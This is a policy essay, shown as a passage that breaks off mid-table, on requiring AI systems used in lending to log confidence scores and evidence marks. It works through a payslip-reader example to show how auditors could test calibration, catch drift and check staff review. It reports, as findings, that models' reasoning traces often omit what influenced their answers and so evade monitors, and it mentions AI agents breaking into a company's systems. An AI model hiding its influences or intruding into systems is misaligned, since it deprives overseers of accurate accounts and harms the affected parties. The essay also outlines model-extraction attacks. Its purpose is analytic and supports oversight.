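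The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces made it harder to tell what the model had done than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because GPT-6 Astra's traces were shorter, and some were empty or nearly empty. But in two tests, one on health questions, added information shifted the model's answers while even long traces gave a rationale that did not appear to depend on it. On the health test, GPT-6 Astra acknowledged using the information more openly in its final answers than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the answer can sometimes reveal what the trace leaves out. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the reasoning text of its Mythos 5 model was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

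The best argument for keeping reasoning traces is that they reveal more about what influenced an answer when the model needs written reasoning to reach it, as earlier research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested this with everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They added a passing remark to the prompt, for example that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. When the remark changed the choice, another AI that knew what to look for detected its influence in 12% of traces. When the model had to piece the same fact together from details scattered through the prompt, detection rose to 51%, which still left about half the cases undetected.

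In the same experiment, a general instruction, of the kind developers might use to reduce bias, cut detection from 16% to 5%, though the remarks still influenced the choices. If a bank told its payslip reader to rely only on the payslip, the wage table could likewise disappear from the traces but still influence the income figures.

A bank may not be able to get the full reasoning trace. Duzan and Stickland received only summaries of the reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Storing only the final answer loses even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55% of 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model.

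Traces are still useful as leads. If Applicant B's trace mentions the wage table, the auditor knows where to look, but the auditor can't conclude from a trace that omits the table that it played no part.

### Marking each input

The trace for Applicant B might read, "The tax deduction is consistent with monthly pay of about €2,450." This plausible sentence could persuade an auditor that the reader had worked out the income from the payslip. A one-word mark, "inferred", would be harder to misread.

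The bank's software can apply that mark without information about why the model produced €2,450. If the employer or another independent source has confirmed the figure, the software marks it "verified". If the figure appears as monthly pay in a document the applicant supplied, but nobody has checked it, the mark is "unverified". Otherwise the mark is "inferred". Applicant A's income would be verified and Applicant B's would be inferred, even if the reader's output gave the payslip as the source of the figure.

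Existing systems make similar distinctions. *K-Dense BYOK* labels the link between an action and a file as "observed" when the tool names the file it is working on. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* mentions methods that mark each statement as a quotation, a compression of the source or an inference from it.

Marks are also much easier to use in bulk. In seconds, an auditor could list every refusal that rested on an inferred income, whereas a single trace can run to thousands of words. Marks are fairly simple to check too, because an income marked "verified" should have a confirmation on file. To check a trace, the auditor would have to change the inputs and run the model again, as the researchers did. These are strong practical reasons to use marks, but it would take an experiment with real auditors to show that they catch more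 errors with marks than with traces.

The categories need careful definition because some figures are neither read directly from a document nor guessed. A payslip might show weekly pay of €565.38, which works out at €2,450 a month. The monthly figure does not appear on the payslip, but it is much better founded than a guess from a job title, so the record should include the calculation. The payslip reader also has to pass the mark to the scoring system along with the figure.

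A mark does not show how much an input mattered, but the bank can test this in the credit model by trying other incomes. In the previous section's example, Applicant B's default probability was 0.58 at an income of €1,550 and 0.12 at €3,350. If it falls smoothly between those points, it drops below the 0.25 cut-off at about €2,700, so the bank would have approved the loan at an income about €250 a month above the reader's guess.

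## What could auditors do with the records?

Auditors could use records of confidence and evidence to test whether a system's stated confidence is accurate, to find weak outputs and to check what staff did about them. To test accuracy, they also need to know the actual outcomes, which lenders rarely learn for the people they refuse. Auditors can often find out how a system behaves on average by running their own tests, but they usually need the record to establish what happened in a particular case.

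| Use | What the record must hold | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing calibration | Each output and its confidence | Outcome labels for a fair sample |
| Comparing groups | Each output and its confidence | Outcome labels, and each person's group |
| Choosing cases to inspect | Confidence, or marks such as "inferred" | Time to inspect them |
| Spotting drift early | Confidence or marks, with dates | A reference period when the system worked well |
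| Checking staff review | Confidence as staff saw it, and who did what and when | The instructions staff had to follow |
| Reconstructing a decision | Inputs and their sources, model version, output | The source documents |

### A calibration test on payslips

Suppose a bank's payslip reader marked 400 incomes last month as 0.9 confident. An auditor gets the true figures from employers and finds that 320 of the readings, or 80%, were correct. Even a well-calibrated reader would not get exactly 360 right every time, so the auditor has to work out whether chance could explain the gap. If each reading really had a 0.9 chance of being right, the share correct would vary between batches of 400 with a standard error of

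√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

The shortfall of 0.10 is 6.7 standard errors, far more than chance could plausibly produce. The reader is overconfident, and the true accuracy of readings marked 0.9 is probably between 76% and 84%.

The batch included 25 payslips in a foreign language, and the reader got 20 of them right, which is also 80%. With so few payslips, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 25) = 0.06, so the shortfall is only 1.7 standard errors. A reader whose 0.9 was accurate would do this badly about one time in ten, so the auditor cannot rule out, from these 25 alone, that the reader is well calibrated for foreign-language payslips.

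The auditor also can't conclude that the reader is equally accurate for both groups. It got 300 of the other 375 payslips right, or 80%, the same share as for the foreign-language payslips. But there were so few foreign-language payslips that the true rates could differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

An auditor needs far more readings to detect a smaller gap. The table's figures are based on the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

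| True accuracy of readings marked 0.9 | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 85 |
| 85% | About 320 |
| 88% | About 1,900 |

At 25 foreign-language payslips a month, the bank would need more than a year of records to have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap. If it kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, it would never have enough. A retention period should therefore depend on the size of the smallest group that anyone intends to check.

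Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If the auditor tested 20 groups of 25 payslips each, about two would show a shortfall this large even if the reader were perfectly calibrated. The auditor should therefore choose the groups in advance, or confirm any surprise on new payslips. In very large samples, even a trivial shortfall can be statistically significant. With 40,000 readings, a shortfall of half a percentage point would be 3.3 standard errors but would hardly matter.

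All these figures assume that errors are independent of each other. If 50 of the payslips came from one employer and the reader misread that employer's layout, the auditor would learn much less from them than from 50 payslips from different employers.

### Group comparisons in real audits

US federal prisons use a points-based tool called PATTERN to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and people with lower ratings can earn extra credits towards early release. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) used stored records to calculate scores for 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019, then compared them with what happened over the next three years. The tool ranked people by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. But its scores for general reoffending overstated the risk for Black,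 Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

Some groups are small even in this large sample. Asian women made up 1.9% of the 5,157 women, or about 98 people. If they reoffended at the same rate as the women overall, about 31%, the margin of error on that rate would be about nine percentage points either way.

The outcome labels are also imperfect, because the review counted mainly rearrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily than others, rearrests do not measure reoffending equally well for every group. The prison bureau has been working on a measure based on convictions, which might change some of the results.

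Auditors can also disagree about which comparison matters. Verma and colleagues mention the best-known example, ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, in that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. People outside the company needed the individual scores to test either one.

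### The people a bank refuses

The payslip test works because an employer can confirm an income whether or not the bank makes the loan. But when the bank refuses a loan, no one can observe whether the applicant would have defaulted, and the people who do get loans are those with the lowest predicted risk. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also occurs in medicine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for further testing.

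The accepted and refused groups can be very different. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

Without a random sample, auditors can learn very little from the data about refused applicants. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 61% if all of them would have. Any narrower estimate depends on assumptions.

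Approving some applicants at random is the most reliable remedy, but it loses money and harms borrowers who cannot repay. A bank could limit the experiment to one in 20 applicants with scores between 0.25 and 0.35. That would provide outcomes for people like Applicants A and B, but none for people with scores of 0.60.

Estimating the missing outcomes statistically is cheaper. Kozodoi's team filled them in many times, using earlier estimates of each refused applicant's risk, and averaged the results. On the Spanish data, this cut the typical error in the model's estimated AUROC from 0.123 to 0.011. The method would be less convincing as a test of calibration if the risk estimates came from the model under audit, because the auditor would partly be checking the model against itself.

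Another method corrects for the bank's choices using a characteristic that predicts default but played no separate part in the decision to lend. Bücker looked for such a characteristic among the German bank's 13, and among six in 1.8 million applications to the US lender LendingClub, but found none that was usable. A lender that tries to predict default will use every characteristic that helps, so a suitable one would probably have to come from information the lender did not have when it decided.

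If people make the decisions, an auditor can compare strict loan officers with lenient ones, a remedy that *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) mentions. If the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, the lenient officers' loans show how loans to some of the people refused by strict officers would have turned out. The bank would have to record who made each decision. The comparison can't be used to assess applicants whom every officer would refuse, and it doesn't work if software makes all the decisions.

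Banks can at least record the same information about borrowers and rejected applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses LendingClub's data for 2012, which covers 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejections. The company's files give the midpoint of a credit-score band for borrowers but a single score for rejected applicants. The loan amounts also differ, because rejected applicants are listed with the amount they asked for, while the amount listed for borrowers may have been reduced. These differences make the two groups harder to compare, and LendingClub could easily have avoided them.

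### Choosing which cases to inspect

An auditor who has time to check 100 of 1,000 payslip readings can use confidence to decide where to look. Say the reader gave low confidence to 100 readings and high confidence to 900. The auditor checks 50 from each group, chosen at random, and finds 20 errors among the low-confidence readings and two among the others. Weighting each group by its size gives the overall error rate:

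0.1 × 20/50 + 0.9 × 2/50 = 0.076

A random check of 100 readings would probably have found about eight errors instead of 22, so the auditor learns much more from this sample about what goes wrong. Without the weights, 22 errors in 100 checks would suggest an error rate nearly three times too high. Only the high-confidence checks in this audit could reveal errors that the reader made confidently.

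Uncalibrated confidence is good enough for this, provided that it ranks outputs well, and marks such as "inferred" can serve the same purpose.

### Spotting drift before outcomes arrive

A bank can watch for changes in confidence long before any loans default. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers:

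ΔH = average entropy in recent cases − average entropy in a reference period

A positive ΔH means the model has become less certain. In the earlier example of a changed payslip layout, the payslip reader's entropy might rise sharply even though the credit scores looked normal. If the payslip reader instead guessed confidently, its entropy would not change, but the share of incomes marked "inferred" would go up.

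Some changes can't be detected until outcomes are known. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) introduced artificial changes into about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of warning signs detected the changes every time the inputs shifted, but missed them when the inputs looked the same and only their relationship to fraud had changed. In a recession, for example, a lender could get the same kinds of applicants, with the same incomes and scores, but more of them would default.

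Companies sometimes also use average confidence as an estimate of accuracy, so an average of 0.9 becomes an estimated accuracy of 90%. Solozobov warns that this fails when calibration worsens, typically by making the model look better than it is. In the payslip test, this method would have estimated 90% accuracy for readings that were right only 80% of the time.

Once outcomes start to arrive, an auditor can test calibration continuously. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, keep a running total that rises when results fit poor calibration better than good calibration. A simplified version for readings marked 0.9, designed to detect a fall in accuracy to 80%, would be

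C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + w_t)

where w_t is ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for a wrong reading and ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 for a correct one. While 90% of readings are correct, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If accuracy drops to 80%, it climbs by about 4.4 for every 100 readings, until it passes a limit and triggers an alarm. The method needs only the recorded probabilities and the outcomes, so an outside auditor could use it without any access to the model.

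### Whether staff reviewed doubtful outputs

Suppose a loan officer must review every refusal whose plausible range crosses the 0.25 cut-off. To check whether this happened, an auditor needs a record of the reviewer, the time of the review and any change to the decision, as well as the range.

Suppose 500 refusals fell under the rule last year and the log records reviews of 470 of them. An auditor can report that staff missed 30. But the log also records that reviewers changed only two decisions and spent a median of nine seconds on each case. Nearly all the refusals may have been correct, or the reviewers may have been approving them without properly checking.

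To find out which, the auditor could have experienced officers review 100 of the 470 cases without seeing the earlier result. If they would have changed 15, the original reviews were probably worth very little. The nine-second figure is weaker evidence, because some cases are easy and an officer may have read the file before opening the review screen. The auditor could also compare how often staff overrule the system at different levels of confidence. If they overrule confident and doubtful outputs equally often, they are probably giving confidence little weight.

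The reasons for overruling the system are worth recording too. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that manually rejects people with a court judgment against them, even when the model would accept them. If the judgment is not in the data, the lender's choices depend on something analysts cannot see, which makes the missing outcomes harder to correct for. In their simulations, estimates of a model's performance became less accurate as such overrides increased.

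### When re-running the system is enough

Suppose Applicant B complains and sends a complete payslip showing €2,900 a month. The bank can rerun its credit model with that income. The model now gives a default probability of about 0.20, so the bank would have approved the loan. The bank needs the old version of the model and Applicant B's other details to do this, but it doesn't need a record of confidence.

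Re-running the payslip reader may not show an auditor why the bank used €2,450. The auditor would need the original record, with the wage-table lookup and the mark "inferred".

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares two kinds of record for software that applies an organisation's rules to proposed actions. An ordinary log of what the software allowed or refused contained enough information to answer two of six audit questions. A fuller record, with the version of each rule, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting them, contained enough to answer all six. Chernov designed both the fuller record and the comparison, so the result is stronger evidence that ordinary logs lack useful fields than that real auditors could answer three times as many questions with the fuller record.

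For simple systems, auditors can work from stored inputs instead of stored scores. PATTERN adds up points for items such as age and criminal history, so the reviewers could calculate everyone's score afterwards. An earlier independent review of PATTERN's data and code had found discrepancies in how the tool scored and coded some items, and the government rebuilt the tool. Bücker's study of the German bank also depended on old files. The published analysis left out three choices about preparing the data, and Bücker recovered them from the original scripts. Repeating the analysis then exposed two errors in the data preparation, though neither changed the conclusions.

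Auditors can also test a system on new cases, which works well for questions about averages. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models and measured how accurately an auditor could estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. Given enough computing power, using more test cases cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contained most of what the auditor needed.

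Outputs were much less useful in another experiment, where a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect this better than chance, no matter how many answers there were. Adding the model's raw score, which is a form of confidence, raised the AUROC by only 0.08 on average, and access to the model's inner layers raised it further. A log of confidence scores is therefore weak protection against a developer willing to falsify its answers.

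Re-running the system is enough if it always gives the same output for the same input and the bank has kept both the inputs and the right version. New tests are enough for questions about average behaviour if the test cases resemble the real ones. Neither method can show what a loan officer saw on the screen or whether anyone called the employer.

### Access and skill

Auditors often cannot run the system. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Investigators in that position depend heavily on the records the company has kept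 and is willing to show them.

AI audits often leave out suppliers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, found that nearly three-quarters were internal and only a quarter discussed vendors' involvement. If the bank buys its payslip reader from another company, an audit that covers only the bank's own software will miss the source of Applicant B's problem.

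*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing leading AI companies, suggests that auditors check random samples of logs to help find out whether a company has left important systems out of the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors already do. A bank examiner could apply the same principle to a missing field by treating any income with no recorded source as unverified.

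Auditors gain little from access to records they cannot interpret. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish annual bias audits, and a city agency enforces the rule. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches that the city had missed.

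A calibration audit would require more skill from such an agency. The arithmetic in the payslip test can be done in a spreadsheet, but it takes statistical training to judge whether the 400 payslips were a fair sample or how far missing outcomes have distorted a result.

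## Could a duty to record confidence do harm?

A badly designed duty could do harm. Firms might tune the figures that regulators judge them on, or avoid measuring doubt because the results could be used against them in court. These risks are good reasons not to penalise firms for low confidence, show staff untested figures or demand repeated sampling for every output. They are much weaker reasons not to store the figures a system already produces and a record of which inputs someone verified.

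### Tuning the figures

Suppose a supervisor ranks banks by how well calibrated their payslip readers are. One bank's reader gets 96% of 500 clear payslips right and 64% of 500 poor scans, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The reader could report 96% confidence for the clear payslips and 64% for the poor scans, or the bank could make it report 80% for everything.

| Measure | Honest figures | 0.80 for every payslip |
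|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| AUROC (0.5 is random) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Errors found by checking the 500 least confident readings | 180 of 200 | About 100 of 200, since all are tied |

Both sets of figures are perfectly calibrated, but the second is useless for deciding which payslips to check. The AUROC exposes this most clearly. The Brier score also favours the honest figures. For a calibrated confidence of p it averages p(1 − p), so the two scores are

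½ × 0.96 × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.134

0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160

In a real sample, the tuned figures would probably look better calibrated than the honest ones, because chance leaves larger gaps in two groups of 500 than in one group of 1,000. The honest reader's calibration error would average about 0.012, and the tuned reader's about 0.009. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove more generally that replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases the measured error on any calibration measure known at the time, whatever the outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) adds that a poor measure can rank a less informative model higher merely because it reports coarser probabilities.

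Hartline and colleagues also designed a measure that gives honest probabilities the best expected score. It splits the predictions into two groups at a random point, adds up the errors in each group and squares the totals. The measure removes the reward for tuning, but a constant 0.80 would still score close to perfect in a large sample because it is calibrated, so the supervisor would still need the Brier score or the AUROC.

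A bank that learns the outcomes as it goes can make its record look calibrated in another way. Suppose its reader has marked 100 incomes 0.80 and only 75 were right. If the bank now gives 0.80 to 25 incomes it knows are right, 100 out of 125 will be right, which is exactly 80%. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) analyses this kind of strategy and proves that, when outcomes arrive one by one, no sound and complete measure of calibration can make honesty exactly the best policy. The Brier score would again penalise the bank, because each certain income marked 0.80 adds 0.04 to the total squared error.

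Banks do seem to have tuned risk figures when enough money was at stake. Large banks estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators use the estimate to set how much capital the bank needs, so banks that are short of capital have the most to gain from reporting low risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared these estimates with actual losses at large US, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. On average, losses exceeded the estimate 0.54 times a quarter. After a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the estimate 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

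Another possible explanation is that the banks' models failed in the 2008 financial crisis, just as their capital ran short. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, so a bank just below the threshold has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank just above it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below, and the quality of a model is unlikely to change that sharply at five breaches. More recently, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk but carried more.

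Researchers could detect this only because the banks had recorded their estimates before the losses happened. The findings are therefore a better argument against tying money to a figure the bank controls than against recording that figure. A payslip reader's confidence doesn't affect capital requirements, but a rule could easily create a similar temptation. If a loan officer had to review every case whose range crossed the 0.25 cut-off, the bank could save staff time by narrowing Applicant B's range from 0.12–0.58 to 0.26–0.37. An auditor would have to test the ranges against outcomes to catch this.

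### Trusting the figures too much

People often can't tell when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities in photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the group with the 80% average noticed that the AI was overconfident. That group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the group with the well-calibrated AI, and the advice improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 12.

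In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback after each practice task. Most people now recognised the overconfidence and followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected good advice more often, so their overall results did not significantly improve.

More detailed confidence figures may not help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw no confidence information got 66% right, and those who saw a single score for each answer got 62%, not a significant difference. A third group, who saw a separate figure for each step of the reasoning, clicked on source links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no figures. The detailed figures seem to have made them check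 less.

Professionals also have trouble using an AI's stated confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 227 radiologists an AI's probabilities for diseases on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet its help did not improve their performance on average. It improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

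Other doctors have trusted AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the recommendations, and this group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output.

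The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that found a larger effect. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a scan, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were correct to build trust, so the effect could be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

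However, automation bias does not depend on a confidence figure, and people still form an impression of the AI's confidence when the figure is hidden. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely AI answers were to be right from the explanations alone. People overestimated the AI's accuracy, and longer explanations increased their trust even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But hedging can also make people more suspicious of AI answers in general. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports earlier research in which hedging lowered acceptance of AI answers without improving accuracy.

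People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI if they find out quickly whether it was right. *Learning to Trust* reports that in the experiment with moving dots, people with an overconfident AI judged its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. But when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. A loan officer who has to wait a year to see whether a borrower defaults gets much less practice.

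All these experiments tested figures or advice that people saw while they were deciding. A loan officer can't over-rely on a number that is logged but never shown, so the results count against a duty to display confidence but hardly against a duty to record it. An auditor who later reads a single "0.95" in a complaint file could still be misled, but unlike the participants, the auditor can compare hundreds of such figures with outcomes before relying on any of them.

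Hiding the figure creates a different problem. If the log recorded a 40% chance that Applicant B's income was correct and nobody told the loan officer, the bank had a warning and failed to pass it on.

### Recorded doubt in court

Applicant B's lawyer would want that log entry, because without it the lawyer might never discover that the bank had guessed the income. The bank's lawyer might therefore advise against calculating confidence at all.

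*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design problem could later implicate the company. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case in which Ford's internal documents about the Pinto's fuel tank helped injured people win damages. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that companies have a perverse incentive to remain ignorant of the harm their systems may do, because they can be liable for failing to act on dangers they knew about or could have foreseen.

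Ignorance is not a reliable defence, though. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm whatever it knew. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests that courts might also start to treat skipping a quick, cheap check of an AI system's reliability as wilful blindness, a deliberate choice not to know. That is a prediction, so a bank's lawyer could reasonably give it little weight today.

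A stronger reply, from Casper and colleagues, is that companies can no longer protect themselves by not writing things down if documentation is compulsory. But this works only if companies must produce the information as well as store it. If a bank had to keep only the confidence figures its systems happened to calculate, it could switch off the calculation. Legal exposure is therefore the most serious objection to a duty only to store information. It matters less for marks such as "inferred", which don't depend on an estimate.

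Records of doubt can also help a defendant. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which laypeople acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, both the radiologist and an AI missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did among those who knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. But the AI hurt the radiologist's defence when it had found the problem and the radiologist had not. A bank could expect similar treatment if its log showed that the system had flagged a doubtful income and staff had ignored the flag.

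Evidence of careful work also seems to help defendants. In a later experiment by the same team, about 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who reviewed a scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not examine why.

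People harmed by an automated system may have to challenge it without the records they need. Michigan's MiDAS system, used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, wrongly accused thousands of people. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how some of them tried to find out in court how it worked. The contractors that built and supported MiDAS resisted handing over its decision rules, saying they were trade secrets. The state agency disclosed that the mailboxes of several contractor employees no longer existed, and some had disappeared after an instruction to preserve evidence. Individual officials argued that MiDAS, not any person, was responsible for the decisions.

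US medicine and aviation offer a partial solution to the fear of lawsuits. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send error reports to registered patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally cannot use those reports in court. The protection does not cover the patient's original medical record. Pilots can report safety problems to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator may not use their reports to penalise them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes.

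A similar rule for lenders could protect a bank's internal study of why its payslip reader was overconfident, but leave Applicant B's log entry available to the court. Protecting the log entry too would remove much of the reason for keeping it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity, argues that good safety documentation also benefits companies, because without it they face unpredictable legal exposure.

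### Personal data and stolen models

The evidence behind a confidence figure can reveal far more about a person than the figure itself. A payslip submitted to a bank may show the applicant's employer, tax status, sick pay and union dues. Keeping copies for years makes any data breach more harmful. EU data protection law also generally requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A mark such as "inferred" involves far less data. The bank would still need the payslip to reconstruct a disputed decision, but it could delete most payslips sooner than the marks.

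Detailed scores can also help outsiders copy a model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrates this on online services that return a probability with each prediction. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression, a simple model that gives each of n inputs a weight w:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each exact probability the lender reveals gives an attacker one equation. With 20 inputs, the model has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen applications could be enough to work out the whole model. (The paper uses a different attack on decision-tree models.) An attacker may also be able to find out whose data the developer used to train the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes a method in which the attacker builds similar models, learns how their probabilities differ between people in their training data and everyone else, and looks for the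 same difference in the target model's output.

These attacks only work if the attacker can submit many cases and get scores back. *Caliber: Cross-Architecture Extraction-Cost Control for Score-Returning APIs*, a separate paper from the *CALIBER* mentioned earlier, notes that a provider can't reliably tell such an attacker from a legitimate heavy user. But if the bank logs its scores without returning them to applicants, an attacker gains nothing unless the log leaks. A leak would be serious because it would expose many inputs and scores at once, but the bank's ordinary log already contains the 0.31, so a leak would expose that score even without a duty to record confidence. Restricting who can read the log is therefore a better way to protect the scores than leaving confidence out of it.

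### The cost for a million decisions

Storing the figures costs almost nothing, but producing and testing them can be expensive. The estimates below are for a bank that makes a million loan decisions in a year, and they rest on assumed prices:

- Storage costs €0.025 per gigabyte per month, and the bank keeps everything for seven years.
- The confidence, range and marks for each decision take up 2 kilobytes, and a scanned payslip takes up 500.
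- The language model costs €1 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and €5 per million that it writes. It reads 2,000 tokens per payslip and writes 200.
- Confirming an income with an employer takes ten minutes of staff time at €40 an hour.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Storing confidence, ranges and marks (2 gigabytes) | About €4 |
| Asking the reader to state its confidence (10 extra tokens) | €50 |
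| Storing the payslips (500 gigabytes) | About €1,050 |
| Reading every payslip nine more times to compare the answers | €27,000 |
| The same, if the reader also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time | €117,000 |
| Confirming 400 incomes a month to test calibration | €32,000 |

The bank could avoid the extra readings by relying on word probabilities or stated confidence. It could also limit repeated readings to doubtful payslips. If those were a tenth of the total, the €27,000 would fall to €2,700.

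Repeated sampling is much harder to justify for long tasks. If an AI agent costs €2 each time it investigates a case, nine extra attempts at each of a million cases would cost €18 million. That is too expensive to require for every output, though the agent could still state its confidence once at the end for very little.

Small lenders would pay more per decision because they would spread the fixed costs over fewer decisions. If it cost €200,000 to add the new fields, connect the payslip reader to the scoring system and test everything, a bank that makes a million decisions would pay 20 cents per decision, while one that makes 10,000 would pay €20. A supplier that sold the same system to many small lenders could spread the cost among them. Casper and colleagues argue that documentation duties are generally far lighter than limits on what developers may do with their systems. That is probably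 true, but €20 per decision would still be a burden for a small lender, which might pass the cost on to its borrowers.

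## How could such a rule be written?

A duty to record confidence and evidence could come from official guidelines, a technical standard, a supervisor or new legislation. Regulators could instead accept reports on how well calibrated each system is overall. Guidelines are probably the quickest way to reach every high-risk system in the EU, but only legislation could clearly add a duty the AI Act does not contain. Published record formats have most of the necessary fields, though they are often vague about what a confidence figure refers to and whether anyone has tested it.

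### Five routes

The dates in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who could act | How binding | When it could take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the AI Act | European Commission | Not binding, but authorities would probably follow them | December 2027, when the logging duty starts | They can interpret the Act but not add to it |
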